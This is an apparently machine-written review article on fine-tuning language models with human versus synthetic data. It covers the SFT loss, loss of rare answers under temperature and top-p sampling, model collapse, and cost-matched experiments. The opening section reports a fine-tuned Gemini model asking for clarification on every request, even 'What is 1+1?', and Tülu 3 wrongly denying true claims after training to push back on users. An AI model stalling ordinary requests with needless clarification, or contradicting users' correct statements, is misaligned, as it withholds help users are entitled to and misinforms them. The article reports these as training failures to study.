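# Natural and synthetic data in fine-tuning language models: gains on targeted tasks and losses in diversity and general capability

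## Natural data, synthetic data and what fine-tuning does with them

Fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a purpose by training it further on examples of what developers want from it. This set of examples is much smaller than the body of text the model first learned from. Examples written by people are natural data, and examples written partly or wholly by a model are synthetic data. The synthetic share is the fraction of the fine-tuning set that is synthetic. Synthetic data is cheap, and developers can generate the kind that suits the targeted task (the task or behaviour they want to improve), so scores on that task can rise quickly. The same training can make a model's answers more alike and weaken its general capability, meaning its performance on tasks that the fine-tuning did not target. Over-specialisation is a gain on the targeted task that comes with these losses.

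Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a team training Gemini 3 Flash on conversations that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written. The team wanted Flash to ask for clarification when a request left out something important, so it generated examples of an assistant doing this. After training, Flash asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". Each training example was reasonable on its own, and the problem was visible only across the whole set.

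Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found a similar failure in Tülu 3, an open model whose published training data let them count the examples behind the failure. About 11,000 prompts in that data teach the model to push back against users. Roughly 250 of these contain false claims about inventions for the model to correct, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to correct false claims but also "corrected" true ones. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had. When Murray and colleagues added questions about real inventions with correct answers, the models they trained made fewer false denials and still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

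### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pre-training, the model starts from random settings and learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. Llama 3's collection contained more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. In Zeng and colleagues' example, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and the given answer is a courteous draft.

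SFT adjusts the model's parameters to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. For a prompt $x$ and a given answer of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the $t$-th token of the answer after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. For example, if the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Training pushes the three probabilities up, and the loss would reach zero if all of them reached 1. The prompt serves only as context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that prompt tokens contribute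 nothing to the gradient, the quantity used to determine which way to move the parameters.

Preference training usually follows. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked (in the professor example, the courteous draft is preferred to a curt "Just say you were busy"). Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), directly raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Others first train a separate model to score answers, then reward the language model for high-scoring ones. To save memory at either stage, developers often use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original parameters fixed and train only small added matrices.

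### Why the model copies more than the lesson

The SFT loss gives every token the same weight, whether it belongs to a greeting, a bullet point, a stock closing line or the correct figure. It also has no term for who or what wrote the text.

Suppose that in a set of similar prompts 70% of the answers open with a bulleted list and 30% with prose. If the model gives the list a probability of $q$, its average loss at that point is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$. This comes to 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and 1.39 at $q = 0.99$, and it is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ is exactly 0.7. The model does best by matching the proportions in the data. The same holds for whole answers. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of training answers to a prompt, and leave out the division by length. The expected loss is then

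$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between data and model, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Ideally, then, a model trained with SFT reproduces the whole distribution of training answers, including their style, length and format. Its outputs should be as varied as the training answers, though real training on limited data only approximates this.

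Fine-tuning can lead a model to copy the length of its training answers. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 grade-school mathematics solutions averaging 457 characters, and the average length of its answers to 50 test questions rose from 289 characters to 426. Copying a format can also reduce accuracy. Murray and colleagues reformatted 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction exercises in Tülu 3's training data, which call for very short replies. Tülu 3 then wrote 70% fewer tokens, often answering with a single word and no reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was not trained on that data, hardly changed.

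Copied habits are harder to remove than you would expect from the formula. Google DeepMind removed the synthetic examples that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise and retrained the model, but the share of its answers that opened this way fell only from 52% to 41%. A related Google DeepMind paper, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that filtering undesirable answers out of SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. Some habits evidently come from sources other than the examples that show them most openly.

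The loss also explains why the model asked for clarification about 1+1. If asking is right for every prompt in the synthetic set, a model that always asks has as low a loss on that set as one that asks with discretion. Google DeepMind's rule of thumb is that too much data of the form "if X then Y" teaches "always do Y". Always doing Y raises the loss only if the set also includes prompts where Y is wrong, paired with answers that do something else.

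### The forms of synthetic data

A model that writes training data is called a generator, or a teacher when a weaker model learns from its text. The most limited use of a generator is to keep the human prompts and replace only the answers. Scale AI's *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for Fine-Tuning LLMs* compares this with rephrasing the human prompts and with writing new ones. New answers worked best when the budget allowed few teacher queries per human prompt. With a larger budget per human prompt, new prompts worked better, presumably because extra answers to the same prompt add less and less.

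Rephrasing also works on whole documents. One instruction to the generator in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) is to rewrite any web page as a full article in the English of Wikipedia. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents a rephrased set of 486 billion tokens. The facts in such text come mostly from people and the wording from a model, so it is synthetic under the definition used here but rather different from text a model produced without a source text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes two other hybrids. In back-translation, a generator starts from verified solutions to mathematics problems and writes new questions to fit them. For the WANLI dataset, a model proposed examples and people filtered and relabelled them.

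A generator can also write both the prompt and the answer. The historical template for this is *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which used OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks. At each step, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it generated the label first and then a matching input, because in the opposite order it tended to produce inputs that all fit the same label. A filter dropped any instruction that overlapped too closely with an existing one. The process produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each task written by people, with 82,439 worked examples.

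The quality of the data was mediocre. One of the researchers checked 200 instances and judged that 92% of the instructions were valid tasks but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Only 54% of the instances had no faults at all. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material nonetheless raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on user data and human annotations, scored 40.8. Untuned GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should, and a model can learn to attempt the task and then finish even from wrong answers in the right form. This fits the account of SFT above, in which the model learns form along with content. Because GPT-3 started from such a low score, the 33-point gain is weak evidence of what such data would do for a model that already follows instructions.

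The remaining form is the generated document, which has no prompt or answer. Alongside its conversations, Google DeepMind generated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers describing a world in which Gemini has the desired traits. The model learned from these as it would in pre-training. Documents were much better than conversations at teaching the model to name the traits, and they had fewer of the formatting quirks of synthetic chat. But the early versions did not reliably change how the model behaved in conversation, and the team worked for many weeks before they did.

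### What "natural" refers to

Studies that add "natural" or "human" data to a synthetic set add quite different things. Some add human-made data for the targeted task itself, as *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) does for helpful conversation and summarisation. Even within that study, people contributed different things. In the SHP dataset, they wrote the text, as comments on Reddit. In HelpSteer3, the best of the human sources for helpfulness, annotators compared assistant responses they had not written, so they mainly contributed judgement.

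Other studies add general conversations between users and assistants on all sorts of subjects, and a model often writes the assistant's side. The general part of Tülu 3's fine-tuning set consists mostly of 100,000 conversations in which real users wrote the prompts and GPT-4 wrote the answers. It also includes 9,500 examples from expert annotators and 7,132 from volunteers. Calling such a mixture human data is accurate for the prompts but not for most of the answers.

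The third kind of material is web text, which resembles the model's pre-training data. Developers can use both web text and general conversations as general data, which they mix in to preserve abilities outside the targeted task. This practice is called replay when the model has trained on that kind of data before.

Much of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from comparing studies that add different data and measure different outcomes. For example, two findings that seem to conflict can both be right. Banerjee and colleagues measured quality on the targeted task and found that mixing human and synthetic examples of that task almost never beat the better of the two sources alone. Google DeepMind was trying to avoid losses outside the targeted task and found that mixing general conversations into its synthetic set helped a lot.

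### Counting the synthetic share

A statement such as "90% synthetic" also needs a unit. Suppose a hypothetical dataset has 1,000 human examples with answers of 1,000 tokens each, and 9,000 synthetic examples with answers of 200 tokens each. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimate for helpfulness data, each human example costs $1.30 and each synthetic one costs $0.0102.

| Counted in | Human part | Synthetic part | Synthetic share |
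|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Answer tokens | 1,000,000 | 1,800,000 | 64% |
| Dollars | $1,300 | $92 | 7% |

Which of these best describes the training depends on how the software averages the loss. The formula given earlier divides each answer's loss by its length, so long and short answers count equally and the synthetic examples carry 90% of the weight. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) uses a plain sum over tokens, which gives the synthetic examples 64%. Unfamiliar text can still change a model more than its share of the weight suggests, because tokens to which the model gives a low probability cause large updates (*Learning What to Imitate*, 2026).

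The share of a budget spent on synthetic data can be very different from the share of synthetic examples in the dataset. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that a budget with 90% for human data buys 14.4 synthetic examples for each human one, which makes the dataset about 94% synthetic. The price of a synthetic example depends on the pipeline. Nearly all of the one cent per example pays for a judge model that votes 32 times on each pair of candidate answers. Generating the conversations for the entire helpfulness set of about 105,000 pairs cost under $16.

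### Three positions on the trade-off

Some researchers hold that training data must include human-written text, because models leave out rare and varied material when they generate text, and each round of training on model output loses more of it, a process known as model collapse. Others hold that mainly synthetic data is better, because developers can produce, steer and check it for much less than human writing costs. Still others attribute the damage from fine-tuning to narrow data, and expect a broader set of examples to prevent it but not a switch between human and synthetic data.

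## The case for keeping human-written data in the mix

The argument for keeping human-written data applies even when every synthetic example in a fine-tuning set is correct and well written. The set can still contain more common answers and fewer rare ones than people would have written. SFT pushes a model to match the proportions in its data, so the model learns the same imbalance. Generating more examples in the same way does not help, because they have the same gaps. On this view, some human text has to stay in the set because it contains rare answers as often as people give them.

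### How rare answers disappear

The narrowing starts in the generator, which learned from a finite sample and tends to give rare continuations too little probability. Sampling settings then trim them further. Developers often lower the temperature $T$, a setting that sharpens the model's probabilities. It raises each probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

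They may also apply a top-p cut-off, which keeps the likeliest options until their probabilities add up to $p$ and discards the rest.

Suppose people answer a question one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time, and the generator has learned these proportions perfectly. At temperature 0.7, the rare answer's share falls to $0.0373/(0.0373+0.8603)$, or about 4.2%. If the generator had learned 8% instead of 10%, the share would fall to 3.0%. A top-p cut-off of 0.9 then removes the rare answer, because the common answer's probability of 95.8% already exceeds the cut-off. Real generators apply these settings token by token, so the loss for a whole answer depends on how many unlikely tokens it contains.

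Mixing the generator's answers with human ones gives these frequencies for the rare answer:

| Synthetic share (in examples) | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 5% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 1% |
| 100% | 4.2% | 0% |

The student's loss in the last column rises slowly at first, then steeply as the synthetic share approaches 100%. A student that matches the mixture exactly has an average loss on people's answers of 0.33 with no synthetic data, 0.35 at 50% and 0.47 at 90%. At 100% the loss is infinite, because the student gives zero probability to something people do say. A real student keeps some probability from pre-training, so its loss stays finite, but you would still expect it to follow a similar curve. Temperature alone doesn't cause this steep rise, and the loss at 100% is then only 0.36.

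### Measuring the gap between models and their training data

To find out whether generators under-represent rare content, researchers need to see what the generators learned from. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, used three families of open models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, whose training text is public or possible to reconstruct. They took openings of three to five tokens from that text, together with the two to four tokens that came next, and had each model continue the same openings. They then compared the conditional entropy of the two sets, which is the uncertainty about a continuation $Y$ that remains once you know the opening $X$:

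$$H(Y \mid X) = H(X, Y) - H(X)$$

Their version accounts for how similar the texts are to each other. They report its exponential, which you can read as an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

For OLMo this number was 339 in the training text and 297 when the model sampled from its unmodified probabilities, a fall of 12%. Top-p sampling lowered it to 287, and greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, lowered it to 219. Pythia and GPT-Neo showed the same ordering, with falls of about 8% under unmodified sampling. At least two-thirds of the gap under top-p sampling was therefore already present in the models' own probabilities, so removing the top-p cut-off would not have closed it. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, which makes them weak evidence about whole answers.

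*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in longer text, with entropy rates of roughly 0.57 to 0.62 per word for model output, compared with 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for speech. The human data come from a general corpus, not from answers to the same prompts, so differences in subject matter could explain part of the gap.

As a remedy, Wu and Farnia also propose generating several outputs for each prompt and giving more weight to the under-represented ones. This needs no new human text, but it can only help with outputs the model has produced at least once, so it would not recover the rare answer that the top-p cut-off removed.

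The remaining step in the argument is that a fine-tuned model reproduces the diversity of its training data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same prompt coincide. Before fine-tuning, three of their four small models gave survey answers that coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those of real respondents. After enough fine-tuning on real responses, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human programmers, and fine-tuning reduced their variety towards the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's coincidence probability differs from that of the data by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)}$, so the difference shrinks to zero as the model approaches its training distribution.

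A student model that learns to match its training data will do so just as readily when that data has lost diversity, which supports the case for human data. But the programming result shows that model output is not always too uniform, so developers have to check how varied a given generator's output is on their task.

### Replacing human examples step by step

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) tested how far synthetic examples can replace human ones on eight datasets. Four were for fact verification, where the model judges whether a passage supports a claim (FEVER, SciFact, WANLI and FACTIFY), and four were for answering questions about a passage (ROPES, CoQA, QAConv and FairytaleQA). The main generator was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now very old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

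For each passage, Ashok and May gave the generator three human examples from the same dataset and had it write either a claim to fit a given label or a question with its answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on training sets of constant size, replacing more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones. The natural data in this study are examples of the targeted task, although WANLI's "human" examples are partly synthetic.

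On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until synthetic examples made up 90% of the training set, then dropped considerably. To examine this drop more closely, Ashok and May fixed the set at 5,000 examples (500 for SciFact) and compared synthetic shares of 95%, 97.5% and 100%. At 97.5%, a set of 5,000 contains just 125 human examples. The table gives question-answering scores on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The last two columns are averages over three runs.

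| Dataset | 0% synthetic | 90% | 100% | 97.5% of 5,000 | 100% of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairytaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

The 125 human examples raised the score in every run on all four datasets, but the size of the gain varied widely. The pattern also held when Ashok and May used GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator, and when they fine-tuned models of between 1 and 30 billion parameters. It became noisy with only 1,000 training examples. The steep drop reappeared in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, but at different shares of synthetic data.

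The curve has the shape the worked example predicts, but it is less clear that lost rare answers caused it. When the label was not specified, about 90% of the generator's claims were true, compared with between 33% and 60% in the original datasets. This fits the narrowing account well, but Ashok and May corrected it by specifying the label, so it cannot explain their results. After the correction, the synthetic sets were often more varied than the human ones on simple measures. In FEVER, for instance, 5.5% of synthetic claims were duplicates, compared with 20.3% of human claims. Synthetic questions also drew on more parts of the passage, whereas people tended to ask about its beginning.

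It may matter more that the synthetic answers were longer and stuck closer to the wording of the passage. On CoQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 36.2% to 13.6% when synthetic data went from 90% to 100% of the mix, but one of the two measures that accept an answer when one text contains the other stayed at 58.2%. The model seems to have often still found the right material but no longer phrased it as the dataset's human writers did, and 125 examples could plausibly teach that phrasing. Phrasing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same measure fell by about 9 points on QAConv and 11 on ROPES.

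Ashok and May's out-of-distribution test makes the same explanation more likely. They trained on two fact-verification datasets and tested on a third, so the model could no longer learn the test set's conventions from the human examples. When trained on FEVER and SciFact and tested on WANLI, the model was 70.0% accurate with no synthetic data, 65.9% with half, 64.8% with three-quarters and 64.4% with synthetic data alone. Accuracy also fell in the other two combinations, by about 7 points overall. Human data was still better, but the decline was steady, and a small amount of human data had no special effect. A developer who cares about transfer therefore can't count on 125 human examples having the effect shown in the table.

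### What a human example is worth

Ashok and May also asked at what price a small amount of human data is worth buying. They fine-tuned models on purely synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve $y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$, where $x$ is the number of examples and $y$ the score. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and used the curve to estimate how many synthetic examples, $e^{(y - a_0)/a_1}$, would have produced the same score.

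On WANLI, matching the 200 human examples took an average of 17,671 extra synthetic ones, or about 88 for each human example. Human annotation is therefore cheaper if a human example costs less than 88 times as much as a synthetic one. (Ashok and May give the ratio as 73, in a sentence that reverses the two prices.) The median estimate ranged from 237 extra examples on FEVER, where scores had levelled off, to 36,901 on FairytaleQA. Because the curve is logarithmic, a small error in the score produces a large error in the number of examples, and Ashok and May advise against taking the largest figures literally.

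These ratios do not prove that human data is the better choice today. In preference training, Banerjee and colleagues find that synthetic data does well at a small fraction of the cost of human data, though its gains level off early.

### Later tests of the claim

Later studies support an advantage for human examples on some tasks, but they don't clearly reproduce the sharp drop. In the study closest in design, *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two Llama 3 models on question answering and story completion, holding the set size fixed at about 20,000 examples. Loss on human test data was already higher when 10% of the examples were synthetic, and it rose gradually as that share increased.

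In story completion, models trained on generated stories did worse than those trained on human ones, even though the generated stories were more diverse. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a shift in distribution, since the generated stories differed from the human ones in length and content. Such a shift is a broader problem than a loss of diversity, but human data remedies it just as well. However, they measured loss on human text, which favours human data because a model can score well by writing like those particular humans, whether or not its answers are any better.

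Synthetic data could help when human data was scarce. Zhu and colleagues started with 2,204 human question-answering examples and improved the results by adding synthetic ones, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again at around 80% synthetic data. In story completion, adding synthetic data steadily worsened the results. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports that, for text classification in several languages, synthetic and human-labelled examples were about equally useful up to 100 examples. Beyond that, the gains from synthetic data began to stagnate while those from human data continued.

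*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) is a clear counterexample. It compares synthetic data with an equal amount of the original seed data and finds the synthetic data much better on every dataset tested. Much of the gain came from replacing only the answers, probably because the generator formatted them better and wrote out its reasoning. Matching the human distribution is the wrong goal when the original answers are terse and correctness is what matters. The case for human data is strongest when the human distribution is the target or when people have knowledge the generator lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reaches a similar conclusion, that leading models need synthetic data but people remain essential at the frontier of model capabilities and for establishing ground truth.

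### Model collapse and the replies to it

Another argument for keeping human data is the risk of model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes how successive models, each trained on the previous one's output, first lose rare content and later converge on output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is chance, because a finite sample can miss rare content. If a model gives an answer with probability 1 in 1,000 and produces 1,000 answers, the probability that this answer never appears is $(1-0.001)^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from a sample without the answer, the answer is lost permanently. Imperfect training and limits on what a model can represent add further errors.

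Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Without any of the original text, later models' perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token, where lower is better) rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly. In one example without original text, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The experiment was harsh because the models generated their data using beam search, which searches for highly probable continuations and so discards rare ones more aggressively than ordinary sampling.

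Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most experiments on model collapse replace each generation's data with the next, whereas real-world data accumulates. They trained series of small language models on a collection of children's stories. The loss on test stories rose with every generation when each new synthetic dataset replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell when the new data was added to the old.

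They explain the difference with linear regression. Let $T$ be the number of examples added per generation, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the data. After $n$ generations the test errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

Each generation adds the same amount of new noise when its data replaces the earlier data. When data accumulates instead, the $i$-th generation makes up only $1/i$ of the data at the time it arrives, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to $1/i^2$. The total error therefore never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times that of the first generation. After ten generations, the error has grown tenfold with replacement and by 55% with accumulation.

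The "real" data in this experiment were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A fixed body of text from outside the loop stopped the decline, but that text was itself synthetic, which complicates the case for human-written text in particular.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, argues that mixing does not remove the damage unless the synthetic fraction of the data shrinks towards zero. Its disagreement with Gerstgrasser and colleagues is partly about what counts as collapse. They consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded over the generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of real data alone. An error that levels off 64% above its starting point is therefore acceptable by the first criterion but not by the second. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) reports that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can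 prevent collapse even as the real share approaches zero, but that without those assumptions collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly.

A result published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026 puts the required amount of outside data remarkably low. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, the preprint of that paper, studied exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian and Poisson distributions. If such a model learns by maximum likelihood from its own samples alone, it always collapses. If each round also includes $m$ data points from an outside distribution $q$, the parameters $\theta$ settle into the long-run distribution

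$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-2m\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \theta)}$$

provided that this expression has a finite total. It can have one even when $m$ is 1, however many self-generated points there are. In these models, a single outside data point per round can therefore be enough to prevent collapse.

Preventing collapse does not ensure accuracy, however. For a Poisson model with a true mean of 10, the formula implies that the fitted mean varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2 when each round includes one outside data point, and about 0.22 when it includes 100. King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but Jangjoo and colleagues write in the preprint that the effect depends on the model and on the outside data. They also caution that large neural networks operate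 in a very different regime, and they have not yet tested the idea on them.

### Why one round of fine-tuning is different

In most fine-tuning, unlike in these loops, a developer trains a student once on answers from a separate teacher. The student's errors never return to the teacher, so they can't compound. The student also starts with what it learned in pre-training, including rare content that the fine-tuning set lacks, though fine-tuning may weaken this knowledge. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes training in a closed loop on a model's own output, which tends to fail, from training with a fixed teacher or checking procedure, which stays stable.

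In the earlier example, one round at temperature 0.7 cuts the rare answer's share from 10% to 4.2%. If the student then becomes the next teacher, with the same temperature and no human data, a second round cuts it to 1.1% and a third to 0.16%. A developer who fine-tunes once faces only the first loss, and can measure it by comparing the synthetic answers with a sample of human ones. The later losses matter when a company trains each new model on its predecessor's answers, or when the teacher learned from a lot of model-written text.

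## The case for relying mainly on synthetic data

A developer can prefer generators to human writers even though generators drop rare answers. The argument for human data compares a generator with the full range of answers people would give, which no developer can buy. Developers can buy a few hundred or a few thousand examples from annotators who disagree with each other and write in different formats, or they can collect forum comments that people wrote for other purposes. For the same money, a generator can produce about a hundred times as many examples, and the developer can discard the bad ones and generate more. On this view, developers should use synthetic data by default and human data only on tasks where it is shown to be better.

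### What a fixed budget buys

Most comparisons hold the number of examples constant, which hides the difference in price. Banerjee and colleagues held the budget constant. They trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on helpful conversation and on summarisation, using SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To make the synthetic pairs, a small model, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, wrote conversations and Reddit-style posts in the voices of randomly chosen personas. It then wrote two candidate answers to each, and Qwen3 32B picked the better one.

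The $1.30 price of a human example is an estimate based on crowdworkers' pay for an earlier dataset. For summarisation a synthetic example costs about two cents, compared with one cent for helpfulness. At those prices, the budgets buy roughly these numbers of examples:

| Budget | Human | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
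| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The score is a win rate, the fraction of 2,048 test prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer from a human dataset. On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Further spending left scores roughly flat for Llama and Qwen and lowered them for Olmo. Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best human source, stayed close to the untrained baseline at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

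Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget where they trained on both, but those budgets went no higher than $1,000. A $13,000 budget for helpfulness might be better spent on human data for two of the three models, since the gains from synthetic data had already leveled off.

On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. The human data came from TL;DR, a set of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Olmo's and Llama's win rates stayed near zero until the budget reached $13,000, and even then Llama scored 0.59, compared with 0.72 for its best synthetic run. Qwen could already summarise before training, with a win rate of 0.41. Training on the first 230 human examples halved that to 0.20, and Qwen needed about 6,000 to recover. With 12,000 examples, costing $15,600, it reached 0.53, still well below what synthetic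 data achieved for a few hundred dollars. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damages an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it.

On the helpfulness task, the advantage of synthetic data is mainly its price. $100 buys about as many synthetic examples as $13,000 buys human ones, but the human examples gave better results on two models. On summarisation, a few hundred dollars buys 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic examples, which is not far above the number of human examples in the largest runs. The synthetic examples seem to have been better one for one, so cheaper annotators would not have closed the gap.

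Some features of the design favour synthetic data. The researchers gave the generator a conversation from Anthropic's HH dataset as a guide to format and length, then filtered its output to match the lengths in HH. The helpfulness test prompts and reference answers also come from HH. This similarity to HH can't fully explain the synthetic data's advantage, because models trained on HH itself did worse than those trained on HelpSteer3. That result deserves some caution, since an appendix lists HH as used only for evaluation. For summarisation, the researchers instructed the judge to ignore whether a summary captured the poster's voice or read like human writing, which removes one advantage human examples might have had.

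The models were also base models, which tend to give long, rambling answers. Their helpfulness answers averaged 372 tokens before training and 82 after training on synthetic data. Some of the early gain probably came from learning to answer briefly and stop, as with *Self-Instruct*.

### Human data that did harm

Training on SHP, a collection of Reddit comments, left all three models below their untrained baselines. The human data that improved helpfulness came from HelpSteer3, where people judged the answers but did not write them, so that improvement is not evidence for training on human writing.

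Banerjee and colleagues offer several reasons for the failure. SHP's preference labels come from Reddit scores, with a comment counted as better if it outscored an earlier one on the same post. Those scores depend on humour, early visibility and forum customs as well as helpfulness. Forum comments also differ in tone from an assistant's replies, so SFT moves the model towards a style the judge does not reward. Models trained on SHP varied the most in answer length, which suggests that the data gave them no consistent target.

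The researchers had already filtered SHP. They kept only four question-and-answer forums, such as those for engineers and philosophers, required the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score, and took at most one pair from each post. SHP still failed, so the problem is probably the preferences themselves, though it could also be the mismatch in style, which this filtering would not have removed.

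This undermines the common assumption that human examples are the gold standard and synthetic ones an approximation. It doesn't show that commissioned human writing would fail in the same way, because SHP is existing text whose writers weren't asked to be good assistants.

### When more synthetic data makes the model worse

Gains from synthetic data levelled off early. Olmo's helpfulness win rate then fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 tier, while the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Llama's summarisation win rate also fell as its share of unfinished answers rose from 1.6% to 8.1%. Whenever the win rate of a model trained on synthetic data changed by more than one point between the $300, $400 and $1,000 tiers, its share of unfinished answers changed in the opposite direction.

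Counting unfinished answers takes much less work than a full evaluation because it needs only a fixed set of prompts and no judge. Banerjee and colleagues recommend it as an early warning, with a full evaluation to follow if the rate rises sharply. A flat rate does not show that further training is safe. The measure also fails for models trained on TL;DR, because summaries in that dataset often lack a final full stop, so a missing one is weak evidence of poor quality.

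The plateau most likely occurred because the data came from a narrow source. One 8-billion-parameter model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all, so later examples probably repeated much of what earlier ones had taught. Despite the personas, the generator kept reusing a few templates, and the researchers had to discard many conversations containing phrases that appeared in more than 5% of the set. A stronger generator might raise the plateau or reach it for less money, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

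The results also come from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained with LoRA. A model judged the responses, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The experiment strongly supports synthetic data as a cheap way to improve a targeted task. Its main limitation is that Banerjee and colleagues did not measure response diversity or general capability. The judge saw only one answer to each prompt, so a model could win 87% of comparisons even if it gave nearly the same answer every time it received the same prompt.

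The price of one or two cents also leaves out the cost of the generator, which was trained partly on human-written examples. This omission hardly matters to a developer who can download the generator for free, but it does matter when considering whether the field as a whole could do without human data.

### Why model-written answers are easier to learn from

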